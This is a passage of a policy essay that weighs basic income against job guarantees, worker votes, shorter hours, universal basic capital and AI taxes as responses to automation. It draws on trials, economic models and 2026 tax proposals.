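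The biggest gap in the evidence is how a basic income would work when jobs are scarce, which is the situation people who fear automation have in mind. The American and German trials took place when employers were mostly short of workers, and American unemployment was below 4% for much of 2022 and 2023. Being able to refuse a job gives workers bargaining power only if the employer would struggle to fill it. If 50 people apply for one post and ten of them withdraw because they have a basic income, the employer still has 40 to choose from and no need to raise the wage. Output wouldn't fall either, because one of the 40 would do the work.

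## What each diagnosis implies for income support

Each explanation for a country's shortage of jobs implies a different remedy, and each remedy has a weakness.

| Main problem | Usual remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Machines leave too little paid work | Basic income | The owners of the machines have to pay for it |
| Spending and investment are too low | Full-employment policy or a job guarantee | Displaced people may not suit the new jobs |
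| Employers decide who bears the loss | Dismissal law, worker votes, shorter hours | Firms may hire fewer people or lose business to rivals |
| A few people own the machines | Universal basic capital | The valuable assets may be abroad |
| Competition makes firms automate too much | Automation tax | Foreign rivals may not pay it |

A country could have several of these problems at once and could combine most of the remedies. The argument is largely about which remedy to try first.

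### If machines leave too little work

Technology leaders mostly favour basic income because they expect machines to do nearly everything. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work within 30 years. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) reports his view that AI will create "radical abundance", which could pay for a basic income for laid-off workers. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, whom McGaughey quotes, suggested that a basic income would give people "a cushion to try new things".

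If automation does destroy jobs, the case for a basic income is strong, because most adults live on wages and retraining won't help if machines can do the new jobs too. Paying everyone also means officials don't have to decide whether a clerk lost her job to AI, a recession or offshoring.

The government would still have to tax the owners to fund a basic income. Stanford Ethics in Society's *Why a Basic Income is No Silver Bullet* quotes the Harvard philosopher Lucas Stanczyk as saying that Silicon Valley's billionaires are "not about to expropriate themselves". His suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't an argument against the policy, and some of them have suggested taxes. Amodei has mentioned taxing AI companies or capital gains. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, and estimated that within a decade it could pay every American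 adult $13,500 a year. Support for a bill that would cost them money would be better evidence of their sincerity.

### Basic income without the robots

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, perhaps the best-known academic defender of basic income, bases his case on freedom rather than automation. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that the right to live as you choose is worth little without the means. He calls having both "real freedom", and says a just society gives as much of it as possible to those who have least. Much of what people live on, such as land, inherited wealth and old inventions, is a gift that nobody alive earned. He would tax these gifts and share the proceeds equally, as the highest basic income the economy can sustain.

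More controversially, Van Parijs counts good jobs among the gifts. Suppose a job pays £150 a day and ten equally capable people would do it for £100. Whoever gets the job receives an extra £50 a day through luck, and he would tax part of that £50 and share it among everyone.

The usual objection to unconditional payments is that people who could work but prefer to surf would live off those who work. The philosopher Debra Satz, who debated with Stanczyk at Stanford, said that such payments undermine the reciprocity on which the welfare state depends. She preferred the economist Anthony Atkinson's "participation income", which people would earn by working, training, volunteering or caring for someone. Van Parijs would reply that the surfer takes only a share of what nobody earned. This argument is persuasive for land but less so for jobs, since it is not obvious that someone who doesn't want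 a job is entitled to a share of the luck of having one. A participation income avoids this problem, but officials would have to check on millions of volunteers and carers.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght note in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?* that the labour lawyer Brishen Rogers, who reviewed their book critically, concedes that a basic income may be necessary in the long run.

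Alex Howlett, who campaigns for basic income, agrees with McGaughey that policy determines how many jobs there are, but draws the opposite conclusion. Howlett argues that labour-saving technology reduces the work an economy needs, and that governments then create more jobs to give people an excuse to be paid. American tariffs keep steelworkers making steel that China would sell for less, and cheap credit keeps failing companies open. Such jobs also take up time that people might have spent better. Howlett's slogan is "People need money, not jobs". On this view, full-employment policy has partly held back the robots by keeping labour in use, and a basic income would let people stop feeling guilty about automating work they dislike.

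The steel tariff is a fair example, but most jobs that policy supports are not like that. If a café hires another waiter after a central bank cuts interest rates, it does so because customers want more coffee. Some people do think their own work is pointless. Thompson (2020), in *Capitalism, Technology and Work*, plays this down, saying that 63% of people in a YouGov poll thought their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. In the original 2015 poll of British workers, 50% said it did, 37% said it did not, and 13% were unsure. Even the 37% figure does not show that the jobs were useless to the customers who paid for them. Howlett's better point is that a rise in employment is not in itself a benefit if the people who took the jobs would rather have had the time.

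Rejecting technological unemployment therefore does not refute basic income. It removes the technology leaders' main argument and makes a large payment less urgent, but it does not affect Van Parijs's argument about justice or Howlett's about wasted time. Supporters who drop the automation argument also have to win over people who think everyone able to work should do so. Widerquist, in *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, urges supporters to confront the belief that people who work less are worth less.

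### Full employment and a guaranteed job

McGaughey wants governments to commit to full employment, which he expects to cost little once businesses believe the commitment. He also wants central banks to pursue full employment, rising real wages and zero inflation. The inflation target could conflict with full employment, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model keeping everyone in work during a burst of automation requires prices to rise for a while.

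In *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020), the American economist Pavlina Tcherneva proposes that the federal government offer a job at $15 an hour, with benefits such as health insurance, to anyone who wants one, rather than rely on business confidence. It would pay for the jobs, while councils and charities would organise the work, such as restoring rivers or helping old people at home. More people would take these jobs in a slump and leave them for better-paid ones in a boom. Since the wage is fixed, the government would not bid workers away from employers who pay more, which should limit inflation. But any private employer paying less would have to match the offer or lose staff.

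Tcherneva thinks a job guarantee is better than a basic income for people who want to work, because a payment does not create a job for them. A basic income also adds to spending in both booms and slumps, whereas spending on a job guarantee is highest when other employers are not hiring.

The best evidence from a rich country comes from Marienthal, part of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In 1933 Marie Jahoda and her colleagues published a famous study of the misery that followed the closure of its only factory. From October 2020 to March 2024 the public employment service offered work to every resident who had been unemployed for a year, or who had been unemployed for nine months and seemed likely to reach a year. After about eight weeks of training, some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a social enterprise that carried out projects for the municipality.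 Everyone received at least the minimum wage set by collective agreements.

In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), Kasy and Lehner randomly divided the first 62 participants into two groups, one of which started four months after the other. They also compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar towns. Nobody who was offered a job after the training turned it down. Participants had more money and security than those still waiting, and also more structure to their days, more social contact and a stronger feeling that others valued them. Their physical health hardly changed.

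Long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared. Kasy and Lehner found no systematic increase in short-term unemployment, which would have risen from 3% to 4.5% if each guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one. People did not stop looking for work in order to qualify, either. Over three and a half years, eligible residents spent 555 more days in work than they otherwise would have, partly because unsubsidised employment rose by 17%.

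Lehner (2023) puts the budget at €7.4 million, or €29,841 a year per participant. Much of this replaced benefits participants would have received anyway. The employment service's spending rose by 28% for a time, and participants' incomes rose by as much. The EU has since provided €23 million for more pilots, according to WU Vienna's *Economics of Inequality*.

These are very good results, but they do not show that a job is better than a basic income, because the comparison group had less money as well as no job. An experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh separated the effect of work from the effect of money. Some refugees received paid work and others received the same money without work. Those with work felt considerably better, and about two-thirds of them said they would carry on for no pay. But refugees there had almost nothing else to do,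 so the result may not apply to laid-off workers with families and hobbies to occupy them. The Brooklyn dockers, who still had one another's company, coped well on a guaranteed income.

A job guarantee also costs much less than a basic income while unemployment is low. At €30,000 each, jobs for Germany's roughly 3 million unemployed would cost about €90 billion a year before any savings on benefits. Paying the German trial's €1,200 a month to about 70 million German adults would cost about €1 trillion a year, though the government could recover much of that by taxing better-off recipients.

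Organising the work is harder. In Gramatneusiedl, jobs had to be designed around the health and experience of a few dozen people. A national scheme might have to do this for millions, then keep running after many of them left for private employers. If AI could do most of the work, the government could still provide jobs, but mainly because having a job is good for people. Some people would welcome that, but others would rather choose how to spend the day, and people too ill to work would need an income anyway. Researchers at INET Oxford, an economics institute, see the two policies as complements that serve different people, which seems right.

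### Votes at work and shorter hours

Other writers focus on the power of employers. Thompson argues that whether a company automates depends on how it makes its money, and that many growing businesses, such as hotels and warehouses, rely on cheap, flexible labour that would not be profitable to replace with robots. He wants the left to focus on saving and improving jobs. David Bush, a socialist, objects that people who propose basic income as the answer to automation treat employers' choices as inevitable. He also claims that capitalism can never automate everything, because only human labour creates profit. This claim depends on Marx's theory of value, which few economists accept, and in Korinek and Suh's model, machine owners still earn an income after labour has stopped being essential. Bush's advice that workers should organise to claim the gains does not depend on the theory.

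McGaughey's programme is the most detailed. He wants workers to elect some company directors or have votes at shareholder meetings. Savers would control the votes attached to their pension investments, and asset managers could not vote without savers' instructions, a rule he says Switzerland adopted in 2013. Students, patients and passengers would have votes in the public services they use. He expects all these voters to favour full employment.

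They may not always do so. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares in hundreds of companies might vote for redundancies at a bank if they raised her pension. The research on German and Finnish boards also found that giving workers a minority of the seats changed little.

McGaughey rejects the economist Richard Freeman's idea that workers should own shares in their employer, because if the company fails, they lose their savings along with their jobs, as many Enron employees did in 2001. He adds that a highly automated firm may have very few employees to own it. This second objection also applies to votes at work. If a company serves a million customers with 200 staff, giving those 200 people votes doesn't help the thousands of workers it no longer needs.

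He also wants the law to shorten working time, starting with a three-day weekend. If output per hour rises by 25%, people can work 32 hours instead of 40, produce as much as before and keep their weekly pay, and the employer's cost per unit doesn't rise. A law would apply to domestic competitors too.

Shorter hours do not reliably create jobs, however. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, and the labour ministry credited the policy with about 350,000 jobs. But the government also cut employers' payroll taxes, which may explain much of the increase. Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that when German unions won shorter hours, hourly pay rose enough to protect monthly earnings and employment did not grow. A better argument for a shorter week than job creation is that it lets workers take their share of higher productivity as free time.

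McGaughey allows basic income a limited role. He wants a default right to an income for anyone who is not in work or at school, with automatic enrolment so that homeless people and others who struggle with forms do not miss out. But he sees no point in taxing workers only to send the money back, because he says a tax-free allowance has the same effect. With a 20% tax, an allowance of £15,000 is worth £3,000 a year to anyone earning £15,000 or more, but only £1,000 to someone earning £5,000.

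People would also gain less from taking a job under his scheme than under a basic income. Suppose the default income is £12,000 and an unemployed woman is offered a job at £15,000. If she takes it, she loses the default income and pays no tax, so she is £3,000 a year better off. With a basic income of £12,000 and a 40% tax on her wages, she would gain £9,000. Supporters of basic income also like that it is paid in advance, so someone who loses her job on Friday still has the payment on Monday. McGaughey's plan avoids sending money to people who don't need it and would raise wages in other ways, but it lacks some of the advantages of a basic income.

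### Whether workers need power first

Stanczyk and the political theorist Alex Gourevitch raise a more basic objection in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018). They criticise intellectuals on the left who treat basic income as a substitute for organising workers, or as a step that must come before it. They argue that a basic income would have to be generous to give workers the power to refuse bad jobs, as supporters say it would, and that a generous one would require very large taxes on the rich. Only a well-organised working class could win those taxes, so workers would already need the power that the payment is supposed to give them.

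In *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018), Calnitsky, who studied the Dauphin experiment, compares this criticism to an old joke about an economist who is stranded on an island with a can of beans and solves the problem by assuming a can opener. Calnitsky accepts that the objection is serious but disagrees with central parts of it. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought a basic income could act as a permanent strike fund, so even a movement too weak to win a generous payment might grow stronger with a small one.

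Historical evidence partly supports both sides. Nixon's plan for a modest income guarantee passed the House of Representatives in 1970 without a workers' uprising, and Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982. But neither was enough to live on, and when oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half.

The objection also applies to other remedies, since business leaders would probably resist a permanent job guarantee or seats for workers on boards, for the reasons Kalecki gave. Organising workers would also be less effective if the pessimists are right about technology. New York's dockers won their guarantee because they could close the port. If AI can run the call centre, a strike by its agents costs the owner very little. The agents could still vote in elections, so the case for winning an income through legislation gets stronger as strikes become less effective.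 The loss of strike power is also a reason to pass such laws while employers still need workers.

### Shares in the machines

A basic income is funded by taxing the owners of machines, whereas universal basic capital makes everyone an owner. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the two in a simple model. In the model, production needs both physical capital, such as robots and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Neither physical capital nor thinking can fully replace the other.

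As long as some essential thinking requires people, wages keep a stable share of national income in the long run. If AI can do all of it, that share falls towards zero. Nearly all income then eventually goes to the owners of chips and robots, which remain scarce, rather than to the owners of AI software, which is easy to copy and becomes abundant. A tax on physical capital, or shared ownership of it, would keep funding income support, while a tax on the use of AI software would raise less and less relative to the economy.

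Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year, of which £40 billion goes to owners of capital. A public fund that owns a quarter of the capital on everyone's behalf receives £10 billion. Now suppose AI triples output and raises the owners' share to 90%, so capital earns £270 billion. The fund then receives £67.5 billion without any new law. A basic income fixed at £10 billion would fall from 10% of national income to about 3%.

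A basic income funded by a 25% tax on capital income would also have grown to £67.5 billion. Growiec and colleagues accept that the two policies can distribute income equally well, but they suspect that the tax would be harder to sustain. Private owners would keep the assets and could move them abroad, understate their value or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly. A fund avoids some of these problems, but a government first has to acquire the assets from owners who will be reluctant to give them up. The fund must also prevent people from selling their shares. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply and a few investors bought them up.

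Growiec and colleagues also describe a basic income, before considering how to fund it, as neutral for inequality. This is misleading because equal payments reduce relative inequality. If one person has £20 a day and another has £180, giving each £50 more leaves the gap at £160, but the richer person goes from having nine times as much to just over three times as much. The paper's own measure of inequality, which divides each income by the average, would also fall. Growiec and colleagues are right that the effect of a real scheme depends on who pays for it.

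The model leaves out how people save and how companies compete, so it can be used to rank policies but not to work out how large a fund should be. One advantage of universal basic capital is that a government doesn't need to know in advance how much work AI will take over. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, describe such a fund as insurance. It pays a modest dividend if wages hold up and a larger one if income shifts to capital.

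### When the owners live abroad

Most countries buy their AI from companies based elsewhere, which makes income support harder to provide. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain as an economy of 2,000 households that uses robots and AI. Competition drives down the profit on robots, because anyone can build more of them. The owner of the AI model has fewer competitors and can charge well above cost. Wossnig sets this extra profit at a quarter of the value added in office-type work, or about 13% of national output, and assumes it leaves the country as a licence fee.

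| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% tax on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing, because local companies deduct the licence fee as a cost. A tax on AI sold in the country raises the same amount wherever the servers are. 3.7% of Britain's current output of about £3 trillion would be £111 billion a year, or about £2,000 for each adult, which would be useful but not enough to live on.

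In a country where the AI's owners live, such as the United States, the profit stays in the country and goes mainly to people who already own shares. The concern there is inequality between residents, which an ordinary wealth tax can reduce. Britain could not apply the same tax to an owner living in San Francisco.

The 69% figure depends heavily on the assumption that foreign owners spend all their profits on the country's assets. If they take all the profit home as goods instead, foreign ownership falls to zero, but the country invests less and its output ends up more than a quarter lower. Wossnig also chose the size of the AI profit rather than estimating it, and AI companies were still losing money when he wrote.

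He disagrees with Growiec and colleagues about what to tax because they disagree about competition. The lasting profit will be in scarce hardware if AI software becomes cheap and widely available, as free Chinese models suggest it might, but in software if a few companies keep the best models to themselves. A broad tax on capital income covers both cases domestically, but countries that import AI would also need to tax AI sales. The United States has threatened tariffs in response to such taxes, and Canada has already repealed its digital services tax.

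### The taxes proposed in 2026

Wossnig lists several AI taxes that American politicians and executives had suggested by June 2026. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge on each token, the small unit of text that AI companies use to bill customers. Mallory McMorrow, then a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a fund for retraining and other help for workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on AI bills, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren favoured taxing the electricity data centres use, and Amodei raised the idea of a 3% tax on revenue from AI models.

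None of these would pay for a basic income. If American sales of AI models reached $1 trillion a year, a 3% tax would raise $30 billion, or about $110 per adult. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost $12,000 per adult a year. The money would provide much more per person if it went only to people who lose their jobs, as McMorrow and Weinberg want.

A fixed charge per token would also be hard to set. The writer Dave Friedman points out that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a million tokens that cost $10 today would cost 5 cents a year later, and a $1 tax on them would go from 10% of the price to 20 times the price. Companies could also change how they count tokens. A tax set as a percentage of revenue would avoid both problems.

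These proposals also differ from the automation tax that would correct the layoff trap, because they apply to every use of AI. They would raise an employer's costs for AI that helps a call-centre agent look up answers as well as for software that replaces her. Weinberg's surcharge has a separate justification, because it roughly matches the payroll tax that American employers pay on wages and so would reduce the tax advantage of software over people.

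Thomas Larsen and his co-authors make a more ambitious proposal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Growiec and colleagues discuss. Countries would cap the production of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The dividend would be close to a basic income, and the cap would slow automation, but the plan would need an international agreement that nobody has negotiated.

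### Whether mass unemployment would require a basic income

If technological unemployment is real, many people will need an income that private employers will not pay them. That alone does not establish the case for basic income, because a government could instead provide the income through public jobs, shares in capital or better unemployment benefits. Satz would put public services such as education and health care first, and fears that a large basic income would leave too little money for them.

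How well a basic income compares with benefits for the unemployed depends on how many people have lost their jobs. Suppose a government wants every displaced worker in a group of 100 people to have £100 a day.

| People out of work | Cost of paying only them | Cost of paying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £500 | £10,000 |
| 50 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| 95 | £9,500 | £10,000 |

If five people in 100 are out of work, a basic income costs 20 times as much as paying the same amount only to the unemployed, and the government has to recover most of it from the other 95 through taxes. If 95 are out of work, it costs only about 5% more, and it makes little sense to ask people to prove that they are looking for jobs when almost none exist. A country could therefore start with generous unemployment benefits and a job guarantee, and move towards a basic income if unemployment kept rising after spending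 had recovered.

The same figures show why ownership matters more as work disappears. The wages of 95 workers can support five people who are out of work, but the wages of five workers cannot support 95, so nearly all the money then has to come from whoever owns the machines.
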